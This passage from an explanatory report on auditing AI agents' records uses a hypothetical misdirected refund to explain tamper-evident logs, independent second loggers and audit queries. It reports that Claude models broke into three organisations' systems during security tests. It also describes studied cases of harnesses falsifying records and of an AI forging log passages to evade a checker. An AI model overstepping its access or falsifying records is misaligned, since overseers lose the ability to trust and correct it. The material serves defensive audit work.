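| Which account did it confirm? | Last four digits | That they match the account on the payment |
| Is there anything else? | Free text | That "something else" comes with an explanation |

The third question works only if the form hides the payment's account number, since the supervisor could otherwise copy it from the screen. It would also have caught the planner's mistake. Suppose the supervisor had called the customer and entered 3318. The payment was going to an account ending in 7702, so the software would have kept it on hold. The rationale in the intervention record might then have looked like this:

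```json
{
  "rationale_code": "called_customer",
  "evidence_reference": "call-30914",
  "account_confirmed": "3318",
  "matches_payment": false,
  "note": "none",
  "note_entry_method": "none",
  "form_opened": "2026-11-12T10:02:11.900Z",
  "form_submitted": "2026-11-12T10:09:40.200Z",
  "release_status": "held_account_mismatch"
}
```

If the supervisor hadn't called anyone, they would have had no reference to enter. They could have chosen "no check made", which would have sent the refund to a second approver. They could also have invented a number, but the software would have found no matching call. Choosing "something else" should also require a second approver, or it will become the quickest way to complete the form.

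A call reference shows only that a call took place. The supervisor could cite a call about another matter, or the caller could be a fraudster who knows the customer's details. A recording would help with the first problem, where privacy law allows one. A call from a private mobile has no reference, so the company would have to accept other evidence, such as written confirmation from the customer.

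The form also takes minutes instead of seconds to fill in, which is reasonable for a $48,000 refund but not for a $20 one. If the checker halts hundreds of payments a day, supervisors will find ways to avoid the form, so the company should require it only for large refunds and reduce the number of needless halts.

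## Protecting the record and obtaining a second account

Even a good form is of little use if someone can change the answers later. Suppose the customer complains a week after the refund, and a manager changes the supervisor's reason in the database from "confirmed with customer by phone" to "bank confirmed the account in writing". An ordinary database would keep only the new text. Companies can guard against this with a seal, a calculation that shows whether anyone has changed a record since the software wrote it. Seals are cheap and work well, but an entry that was false when it was written can still have a valid seal. To find out whether the entry was true, an auditor needs a second account of the same events from a source that the first writer doesn't control.

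### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it. The small software library that Ojewale and colleagues built for their audit trail does this in four steps:

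1. The software starts from a fixed value, the word "GENESIS".
2. It hashes the first entry together with that value and stores the result.
3. It hashes each later entry together with the previous entry's hash.
4. To verify the log, an auditor's program repeats the whole calculation and names the first entry where its result differs from the stored one.

Here is the chain for the refund. Real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters, so these are shortened and invented.

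| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Checker halts the refund | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | Supervisor releases the halt, "confirmed with customer by phone" | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Payment service sends the money | 7c02 | e95b |

The manager now edits the reason in entry 2. The auditor's program recalculates entry 1 and gets a41f, as expected. For entry 2 it gets 30d8 instead of 7c02, so it reports a mismatch there. A manager who knows how the chain works can try harder:

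| What the manager does | What the auditor finds |
| --- | --- |
| Changes only the reason | Entry 2 doesn't match its own hash |
| Also replaces 7c02 with 30d8 in entry 2 | Entry 3 still refers to 7c02 |
| Recalculates every hash from entry 2 onwards | Nothing, unless somebody else kept e95b |
| Deletes entry 3 | Nothing, unless somebody else kept e95b |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a test in which the check caught changes to an entry's identity, model, time or tool but, again, missed deletions from the end of the chain, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. The company therefore has to give the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals. For this reason, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, lets the operator fetch the latest hash and store it outside the system.

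Deleting a customer's entry to comply with data-protection law would break a hash chain. aiAuthZ hashes a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the company can erase the content when the retention period ends and the chain still verifies. The auditor keeps proof that somebody made a decision and what it was, but loses the reason if it was part of the erased content.

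### Signatures, Merkle trees and public logs

Digital signatures make it harder to pass off a recalculated chain as the original. The logging software creates two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it gives to the auditor. It uses the private key to produce a signature from each entry's hash and stores the signature with the entry. The auditor uses the public key to check that each signature matches its entry. In the refund case, the manager could still recalculate the hashes but couldn't sign the new ones without the private key. But if a company keeps that key on the same machine as the harness, anyone who controls the machine can re-sign a rewritten log.

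A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left. With an odd number of entries it can use the last one twice:

```
                 root
               /      \
             A          B
           /   \      /   \
    entry 1  entry 2  entry 3  entry 3 (again)
```

The manager's edit changes the hash of entry 2, and therefore A and the root, but not B. The tree also lets the company prove that an entry belongs to the log without showing the others. For the release, the company hands over entry 2, the hash of entry 1, and B. The auditor hashes entry 2, combines the result with the hash of entry 1 to get A, and combines A with B to get the root. For a log of 1,000 entries, this takes about ten hashes, and the auditor doesn't have to read about any other customer.

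The root is only useful if the company can't quietly replace it. A public transparency log solves this by putting the root where outsiders can check it. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, lists the certificates that identify websites. A refund company could use such a log as follows:

1. Every hour, the company sends its latest root to the log.
2. The log's operator adds the root to a Merkle tree of its own and returns a proof that the tree contains it.
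3. Anyone can check that today's version of the log still contains everything in yesterday's.
4. Months later, the auditor recalculates the root from the company's entries and compares it with the published one.

If the manager had edited the release and re-signed every entry, the two roots would differ. The auditor would know that something in that hour's entries had changed, though not necessarily what.

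Publication also prevents a company from keeping two versions of its log and showing one to its insurer and the other to its regulator. Each version can be a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tried four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated events. In their design, each entry's hash appears only in the next entry, so the chain alone missed edits and deletions at the end of the log. Adding a Merkle tree made those changes detectable. Neither method detected any of the ten cases with two versions of the log, but comparing the versions with published roots exposed all ten.

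Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party runs. They estimate that publishing one root for every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have never agreed on a neutral log. For an internal audit, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough. A company and its regular auditor can agree on a transparency log or a timestamping service.

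A published root doesn't protect entries made after it. An intruder who takes over the machine could alter those, as well as anything the machine logs from then on. The root also can't restore a lost entry, because it is only a hash.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade records by how well they resist tampering:

| Level | Protection | What the manager could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
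| 0, none | No way to verify the entries | Change the reason unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hash protects their content | Change the text, with enough control over the storage |
| 2, hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it | Recalculate the later hashes, if nobody outside kept the last one |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system | Rewrite and re-sign the log, with access to the private key |

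The highest level adds little delay. Nian and colleagues timed Aegis, a checkpoint for agents' tool calls, at a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe the tool in *AEGIS*. It applies the company's rules, searches each call for signs of risk, can hold a call for a human, and chains its signed entries together. It took under 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls, while a language model typically needs between one and 30 seconds to respond. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls.

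Sealing probably accounts for little of those 8.3 milliseconds, which also include a network round trip and the risk checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed a median of only about 48 microseconds to record and seal an event, so delay is a poor reason to leave a log unsealed.

### False entries with valid seals

A seal protects whatever the harness wrote, even if it is mistaken or deliberately false. Suppose nobody reviewed the refund and a timeout rule released it, but the harness logged the release under the supervisor's name. The software would hash and sign that entry like any other. An auditor could later prove that nobody had altered the entry, but that check would not reveal that the entry was false when it was written.

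In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the harness of aider, an open-source programming agent, and then made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a claim the model had never written, that the agent had re-run all the tests and they had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

Under a courtroom rule, what a party says about its own conduct doesn't prove it. Most agent records are accounts of this kind. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for programming. It found that in all sixteen, only the harness wrote its record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of these had a checksum that the harness calculated itself. A model from a second company agreed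 on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last one partial credit. Human annotators checked a sample of the models' other verdicts, but not these. The study did not include products with secret source code, such as Claude Code.

Records can also be wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model made several calls in one reply, or added an option the harness didn't accept, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model for another. It saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues ran the software as released with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and 19 runs had at least one gap.

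If the payment agent had tried to send the refund twice in one reply, a harness like this would have left no trace of the attempt. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record whether it was one of the 33.

### What careful readers missed

Dai and colleagues tested how often readers notice that something is wrong with a record. They ran each of five harnesses twice on fourteen programming tasks, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model, producing 140 records. Eight tasks recreated failures from real companies' systems, and six came from a standard benchmark. Three AI models then read the records. They had to say what had gone wrong, quote their evidence, and state whether each quotation rested on more than the agent's own words. A program checked where the quotations came from.

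In a separate test, the researchers removed, rewrote or invented one passage in each of 115 records. They then showed readers the altered and original versions in separate sessions.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence that was corroborated | Altered records it flagged | Unaltered records it flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
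| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming the fault when they had the record, but with only the finished code they named it in 17% of runs or fewer. They also overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even though the researchers counted tool output recorded by the harness as corroboration. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness hadn't written.

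Claude Sonnet 5 was the best overall at spotting alterations, catching about half. Gemini caught more, but it also flagged two in five honest records, so an auditor who relied on it would waste a lot of time. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, repairing their method five times until a model that saw both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one. Cruder tampering would presumably be easier to catch.

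The wording of the auditor's question also matters. When the researchers asked what had happened in the 14 runs with invented test results, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the false sentence as the agent's own report every time. When they asked whether the record was faithful, it flagged all 14 because the record contained no output from the supposed tests. An auditor can check "confirmed with customer by phone" the same way, by asking what traces a real call would have left. This approach doesn't work for omissions. When asked whether the 14 records with a missing reply were faithful, the model called seven unfaithful, a rate hardly higher than for honest records (five of 13).

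More capable readers might be better at detecting forged passages, but they would still struggle to notice a skilful omission, because the remaining text can be consistent with itself.

### Adding a second writer

A harness has to communicate with the model, and it has to act on something outside itself. Dai and colleagues put a second writer, a logger outside the harness's control, at both of these boundaries. It works as follows:

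1. A relay between the harness and the model keeps a copy of every request and every reply.
2. A monitor on the computer logs each program the agent starts and each file it changes. In later tests it also logged whether each program reported success or failure.
3. The logger stores both accounts in a hash-chained ledger, and a public service timestamps the latest hash.
4. After the run, a program looks for each passage of the harness's record in the ledger. If a passage has no counterpart, the harness invented or changed it.
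5. The program then looks for each item from the ledger in the harness's record. If an item is missing, the harness left it out.

The search in step 5 detects only removed text, so the program also needs to check in the opposite direction for invented passages. The program needs a short list of exceptions for text that a harness may properly write itself, such as its own error messages.

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
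| --- | --- | --- |
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 under the exceptions fixed in advance |
| GPT-5.5 runs, all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing, because the researchers fixed every rule before the records existed. The program reported missing items in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had actually dropped those tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from other runs, and the program flagged all of them.

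The false-alarm rate in the DeepSeek test is less reliable because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the program flagged 37 of the 115 honest records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, which is harmless. A company that installs a second writer should expect a similar period of adjustment for each new record format.

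Dai and colleagues also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to forge passages that would pass. It found one weakness, which let through about a third of its 100 attempts. After a small repair, all 50 attempts in a second round failed, though the new version also flagged a few honest records from one harness.

The ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The researchers' copy took up 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the logger kept each version. The relay added about a millisecond to each model call. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

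In the main set of runs, giving the AI readers the ledger changed their success at naming the fault by two percentage points or less. The company should therefore have a program make the comparison and the auditor investigate the differences.

### A second account of human decisions

These experiments covered single programming agents on tasks of at most seven minutes and included no payments. Where a product normally asked a person for confirmation, the researchers had supplied the answers in advance. The results therefore don't test records of human interventions, though they are strong evidence about a harness's account of its model.

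A supervisor's click may never pass through the model, so to check it, the refund company needs a second account from the system where the click took effect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case. A firm's agent sends emails with attachments to outsiders, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each one first. The agent, the server that issues approvals, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through each keep a log.

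For one email, all three accounts list the same recipient and attachment. For another, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window and the gateway shows that the email went out, but the approval server has no matching approval. That email therefore broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete for that period, although the agent's log alone would have looked like proof of consent. The auditor couldn't tell whether a third email broke it, because the server's log for that hour had been lost in a storage migration.

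In the refund case, the company could compare the harness's record with four other accounts:

| Harness's record | Second account | What a match would confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner passed on an account ending in 7702 | Relay between the harness and the model | The planner wrote that number, and the harness didn't alter it |
| The checker halted the refund | Payment service's log | The halt reached the payment service |
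| supervisor-17 released the halt | Log of the supervisor's console | The release came from that login, not from a timeout rule |
| "confirmed with customer by phone" | Phone system's log | A call took place |

Here too, each log should be checked against the other. If the payment service logged a release that the harness didn't, somebody may have bypassed the normal process. The entries need a shared correlation identifier and details such as the amount and the recipient. Otherwise an approval for one payment could appear to cover another.

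### What the second writer can miss

The harness may give the model the same false information that it puts in the record. The relay then copies that information into the ledger, and the two accounts agree. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failed test results into passes before either the model or the record received them. The log of model traffic couldn't reveal the change. The monitor on the computer had logged the failure reported by the test program itself, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where the harness falsified results. For refunds, copies of the agents' conversations therefore aren't enough. If the harness sends the payment agent a false message that the supervisor has released the halt, only the console's log can show that nobody did.

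The logger also has gaps. The last tool output of a run never returns to the model, so when a harness changed that output, the monitor could confirm only whether the program had succeeded, not what it had printed. No second account covers the instructions that the harness itself writes for the model. An action that avoids every monitored route leaves no record, so the researchers confined the harness to a closed network whose only exit was the relay. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs.

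The company that runs the harness usually runs the second writer too, so it could rewrite both records. A record held by another firm is better protection. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the model's provider kept copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly. For two harnesses that the researchers added later, the provider returned copies of only about 73% of the calls. The refund company also has other outside records, including its bank's record of the payment and its phone company's list of calls. It should find out early how long those firms keep them.

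### Confirming that somebody gave a reason

If the console keeps its own log as a second record, the auditor can confirm that somebody using the supervisor's login entered "confirmed with customer by phone" at 10:02:14.3, before anyone knew that the money had gone to the wrong account. The manager couldn't then substitute a better reason, and the supervisor couldn't later claim to have given a different one.

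None of this makes the reason true. In their scoring, Dai and colleagues accepted a reader's quotation of the agent's own words from the ledger as evidence that the agent had said them, but not as evidence of the fault those words described. An auditor can check part of what the supervisor said against the phone system's log. The log contains no call, which counts against the reason, though even a matching call wouldn't show what led to the release.

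The relay keeps the text the model produced as the record of an AI agent's reason, so an auditor can tell whether the harness shortened, changed or invented it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action a model proposed but deliberately omit its reasoning, because reasoning differs between providers, can contain private information, and may be covered by a contract that forbids customers to log it. A company that adopts their design needs a separate field for the agent's stated reason, and the second writer has to cover that field too.

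According to Zhao and colleagues, even a complete set of records can't show what an approver understood or intended. Better logging therefore can't establish whether the supervisor believed those five words.

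## Querying the records and rebuilding the chain of events

An outside auditor investigating the misdirected refund starts with one lost payment and perhaps several million log entries, most of them about other customers. Before tracing the payment back to the people and agents behind it, the auditor needs permission to read the entries and some assurance that none are missing.

### Who may read the records

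Sato's Governance Audit Record draft distinguishes four roles:

| Role | Who holds it | What they can read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human decision-maker | Someone who approves or refuses agents' requests, such as the supervisor | Only what came with the request |
| Internal auditor | A registered reviewer who doesn't decide on requests | The event log, the stored reasons, session summaries and alerts |
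| External auditor | A regulator, accounting firm or other outsider | Material within a scope and time limit set by the company |
| Self-audit | A function of the logging software, not a person | Its own log, after every new entry |

No auditor can change an entry. The draft also bars internal auditors from deciding on agents' requests, so that people can't suppress findings about their own decisions. At the refund company, alerts about hasty releases therefore couldn't go to the supervisor, or to a manager who covers for the supervisor at lunch. A small company may struggle to find anyone else to receive them.

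When the company gives an external auditor access to the records, the software logs the auditor's identifier, who granted the access, what it covers and when it expires. It adds another entry when the access ends. The company should also log every query and who ran it. Otherwise a manager could find out which releases the auditor has been examining, or an employee could browse customers' refunds, without anyone noticing.

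Under Sato's draft, external auditors produce an "audit package" and never see the underlying log directly. The package contains all the log entries, session summaries, alerts and reasons within the auditors' scope. The software signs a hash of the package and records who produced it and when, so a court can later check that nobody has edited it.

The package is meant to be complete within its scope, but the company chooses the scope. If the company allowed access only to refund-88213, the auditor would see a release after 2.9 seconds but couldn't tell whether supervisor-17 released every halt that quickly, or whether the planner got other account numbers wrong that week. A fairer scope would cover all halts and releases in the previous six months, and all runs of the same planner version. The phone system's log would need a separate agreement, because the logging software doesn't hold it.

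The draft recommends keeping session summaries for at least 12 months, twice the AI Act's minimum. The company has to keep its old public keys for at least as long, or the auditor can't verify old signatures. If an attacker obtains a private key, the company adds an entry identifying the key and the period in which the attacker could have used it. Entries signed in that period stay unchanged, but the auditor treats them as suspect.

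### What a reviewer learns from withheld material

An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to publish may reach a different conclusion. The research organisation METR reviews AI companies' assessments of the risks from their own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with developers' intentions). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one.

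They worked from Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had no reason to rate the monitoring lower.

Jurkovic and colleagues still had only a report, not the records it was based on, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

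About two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), conducted on better terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

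Neither review concerned intervention records, but the refund company's auditor should ask for the same right. Readers can allow for redactions in a report if they know how much the missing part matters.

### Redaction and personal data

Intervention records contain customers' names, account numbers and remarks about employees, but the auditor rarely needs all of this information. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing fixed identifiers as keyed hashes and putting the full text in a separate store with restricted access. Account numbers could be handled the same way.

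An ordinary hash would do little to protect an eight-digit account number, because there are only 100 million possible values and anyone with a computer could hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, and this search doesn't work without it. The auditor can still tell when two entries concern the same account, because their keyed hashes match, and can ask for the real number if it matters.

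Free text is harder to protect because a supervisor might type the customer's name or mention an illness that explains a late refund. The company can redact these details before handing over the entry, but it should mark each redaction and explain why it was made. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the supervisor's reason was redacted or never entered.

Customers may ask a company to erase their data. Sato suggests replacing personal identifiers in archived entries with pseudonyms and leaving unchanged the fields that show the order of events. The seal on the entries stays valid if it covers only hashes of the personal data.

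Some people should see only a small part of the record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that developers, auditors and affected outsiders need different views, all linked to the same action identifier. A useful view for the customer who never received the $48,000 would show which payment went astray, which company was responsible, on what authority it acted and how to get the mistake corrected. It wouldn't need to include the planner's prompts.

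Few published designs seem to explain how to challenge an agent's action or recover from it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on AI agents and found a clearly visible monitoring trace in 37. Only one document clearly described a way to challenge an action, and two described how to recover from one. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed documents rather than a representative sample, and companies may have procedures that they don't publish.

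### Checking that the records are complete

A query returns only what is in the database, so the auditor should look for missing entries first.

1. **Check the numbering.** The payment service's log should contain entries 881, 882 and 883. If 882 is missing, the log has lost the release. Brief gaps can be harmless, but Sato warns that an attacker who can influence the timing of sessions could keep causing them until staff stop paying attention to the alerts.
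2. **Match entries across systems, in both directions.** Every release in the harness's log should have a partner in the console's log and the payment service's log, and the reverse.
3. **Follow every reference.** If the release refers to int-0046, that entry should exist. An earlier version of Sato's draft accepted references from one session to another without checking them. The current version requires the software to check each one and raise an alert of the highest severity if it leads nowhere.

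These checks won't reveal a system the auditor never knew about. The auditor should therefore start with a list of everything that ought to have kept a log, and get that list from someone other than the people who supplied the logs.

Anthropic's search for security incidents in its own tests shows how easily a large set of records can be overlooked. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic wrote at the time that the earliest incident dated to April, so records of it had existed for about three months by then.

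The search had missed some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search covered the runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, earlier than the other three.

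Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This second search is more convincing because it didn't depend on anyone's belief about which runs mattered. The gap was found because Anthropic had to prepare its records for an outsider, which is a good reason to hold a practice audit before an incident.

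### Three standard queries

The queries below are worth running in every audit. They use SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and assume that the company has loaded all its entries into a table called `records`, with one row per entry and columns named after the record's fields.

**Interventions without a reason.** This query also catches a few entries that might as well be blank:

```sql
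SELECT record_id, time, type, intervener_id
FROM records
WHERE type IN ('halt', 'block', 'edit', 'approve', 'refuse',
               'redirect', 'release_halt', 'take_over')
  AND (rationale IS NULL
       OR lower(trim(rationale)) IN ('', 'none', 'ok', 'n/a'));
```

The query wouldn't return the supervisor's release, whose reason is five words long. To find it, the auditor could replace the last two lines with `AND evidence_consulted = 'none cited'`, which lists the interventions for which no one cited evidence.

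**Releases within five seconds of a halt.** This query pairs each release with the halt that prompted it:

```sql
SELECT r.record_id, r.intervener_id, r.time - h.time AS gap
FROM records r
JOIN records h ON h.record_id = r.trigger_record
WHERE r.type = 'release_halt'
  AND h.type = 'halt'
  AND r.time - h.time <= INTERVAL '5 seconds';
```

In the refund case, the query returns int-0047, supervisor-17 and a gap of 2.9 seconds. It uses the recorded trigger rather than the most recent halt, because a supervisor may have several halts on screen at once. If different machines logged the two events, the auditor has to correct for clock error before using the gap.

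The query gives the auditor a short list of releases to look into, not proof of carelessness.

**Overrides by person and reason code.** Here an override means that a person released a halt, changed an action, sent an agent off to do something else or took over its work:

```sql
SELECT intervener_id, rationale_code, COUNT(*) AS overrides
FROM records
WHERE intervener_kind = 'person'
  AND type IN ('release_halt', 'edit', 'redirect', 'take_over')
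GROUP BY intervener_id, rationale_code
ORDER BY overrides DESC;
```

Suppose the company has introduced reason codes, and the query returns 212 overrides by supervisor-17 coded "called_customer". If the phone system lists only 40 calls from that desk in the same period, most of those reasons are probably false. The auditor also needs to know how many halts each supervisor handled. A supervisor who released 212 of 215 halts has a different habit from one who released 212 of 900, unless the checker was malfunctioning during the first supervisor's shifts.

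### Checking rules over time

A query can list suspicious entries, but many rules concern the order of events. For example, a halted payment may go out only after somebody releases the halt. In a form a program can check, the rule is that if a halt *h* happened before a payment *p*, some release *r* of that halt must satisfy *h* → *r* → *p*, where the arrow means "happened before".

A program can check this by reading the entries in order and keeping a list of open halts. The checker's halt adds payment-5521 to the list, and the supervisor's release removes it. When the program reaches the payment entry, payment-5521 is no longer on the list, so the company complied with the rule. If the money had left before the release, the program would have reported a violation.

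The refund case gives all three possible answers, including "undecidable":

| Rule | What the record contains | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A halted payment may leave only after a release | The release, followed by the payment | Comply |
| Every release must cite evidence | "None cited" | Violate |
| A supervisor must call the customer before releasing a halt | A claim about a call, with no reference | Undecidable |
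| A second person must review every release within 24 hours | No review yet, in a log exported six hours later | Undecidable |

Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of a company's rules that can be checked from its record. Here, that share is two out of four. The company could check the fourth rule by exporting the log again the next day. Checking the third requires the phone system's log.

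The second and third rules have much the same purpose, but checking them gives different answers. Auditors can easily check a rule about what the supervisor must write down, but they usually need evidence from outside the records to check a rule about what the supervisor must do. A company that wants good audit results will be tempted to write only rules about what must be written down.

"Comply" can also mean only that a rule never applied. If somebody switched the checker off in November, no payment was halted, so the company complied with the first rule. The program should therefore report how many cases each rule applied to.

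### How many records to read

Auditors can't read every entry that no query has flagged, but they still have to read a sample, because a well-written false reason looks like a true one.

Suppose a share *p* of the company's releases have a false reason. A release picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* releases picked at random are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one release with a false reason is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

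If 1% are bad and the auditor reads 299, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or just over 95%. With 298 it falls just short. The required sample grows quickly as bad records become rarer:

| Share of bad records | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the company hardly matters, as long as it has many more records than the sample. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises a bad record when they read it. An auditor who notices only half of the bad records needs to read 598 records instead of 299, because the share they can detect is 0.5%. The auditor must also choose the sample at random from the complete list, because the result is worthless if the company picks the records.

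If an auditor checks a random sample of 299 releases and finds nothing wrong, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of all releases are bad, but in a year with 20,000 releases almost 200 could still be bad. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single incident. If one of those 20,000 releases was bad, the sample would have a 1.5% chance of including it. A sensible auditor reads every release above a certain amount and everything on the five-second list, then samples the rest.

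### Turning entries into a graph

To explain one particular payment, the auditor has to link the entries together. The result is a graph, in which each entry is a point and arrows lead back from it to the earlier entries it depended on. Here are the entries for the refund, with invented labels for the three routine steps that came before the halt:

| Entry | Event | Depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
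| act-0043 | An employee asks for the refund | Nothing earlier in the log |
| act-0044 | The planner passes on the wrong account number | act-0043 |
| act-0045 | The payment agent prepares the payment | act-0044 |
| int-0046 | The checker halts the payment | act-0045 |
| int-0047 | The supervisor releases the halt | int-0046 |
| int-0048 | The payment service sends the money | act-0045 and int-0047 |

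The arrows form two paths back from the payment. The first goes through the payment agent's instruction and the planner to the employee who asked for the refund, and shows why the money went to the wrong account. The second goes through the supervisor's release and the checker's halt, then joins the first at the payment agent's instruction. It shows why the halt didn't prevent the payment.

If the company keeps these links in a table called `links`, with one row for each arrow, the fourth standard query finds **all ancestors of the payment**:

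```sql
WITH RECURSIVE ancestors AS (
  SELECT parent_id
  FROM links
  WHERE record_id = 'int-0048'
  UNION
  SELECT l.parent_id
  FROM links l
  JOIN ancestors a ON l.record_id = a.parent_id
)
SELECT a.parent_id, r.time, r.type, r.intervener_id
FROM ancestors a
LEFT JOIN records r ON r.record_id = a.parent_id;
```

The query starts with the payment's two parents, then finds their parents, and continues until it finds nothing new. It returns the other five entries in the table. If one of them has been deleted, its label still appears, with blanks in the other columns, because a later entry refers to it.

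The auditor can also follow the arrows forwards from the planner's message to see whether the wrong account number ended up in any other payments.

An ancestor is an entry that could have influenced the outcome. Whether it made any difference, and how much, is a separate calculation.

### Inferred links and attested links

The graph's usefulness depends on which links it includes. Most tracing software gives each step a parent identifier, which usually shows which program started which. The payment's parent might then be the payment agent's run, with no link to the supervisor, because the supervisor didn't start any program. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the dependencies.

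Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that whoever sends a message should state what it is based on. Their system was designed with AI-controlled robots in factories in mind, but the format would suit payments too. Each message has five parts, written *m* = (*a*, *π*, *C*, *φ*, *σ*):

| Part | In the supervisor's release |
| --- | --- |
| *a*, the author | supervisor-17 |
| *π*, the content | Release the halt on payment-5521 |
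| *C*, the citations | The hash of the checker's halt |
| *φ*, the intended effect | payment-5521 changes from "held" to "allowed" |
| *σ*, the signature | Made with the supervisor's private key, covering the other four parts |

Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission. By citing the halt, the supervisor attests that the release was a response to it, and can't easily deny later that they knew about the halt. The auditor can use the message's intended effect to check whether the message achieved anything, since a release changes nothing if the payment was never on hold.

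In practice, the supervisor would click a button and the console would add the citation, so the signed link would show which halt the console cited, but not whether the supervisor had read the record of that halt.

A message's author can also cite other messages in bad faith. Du and Chen describe an agent that gives a harmful command only when a colleague's harmless message is present, and cites that message. All the signatures are valid and the harm did depend on the colleague's message, but the colleague did nothing wrong. Du and Chen therefore don't treat involvement in an outcome as proof of guilt.

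Citations between messages may not show where a piece of information came from. The planner could have taken the account number from the customer's file, from an old conversation or from a summary of one. Shah and Kathrotia therefore log the inputs and outputs whenever the harness moves information, for example when it shortens a long conversation or saves something to memory. They cite tests in which software that shortened conversations kept on average only 17% of the users' constraints. If the employee had written "use the new account" and a summary dropped those words, a graph of messages alone would suggest that the planner had ignored the instruction. Adding links from these logs would let the auditor see that the planner never received it.

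### Sorting the evidence

Before relying on the graph, the auditor should check each entry. Audita sorts messages into three groups:

| Group | Test | Possible example |
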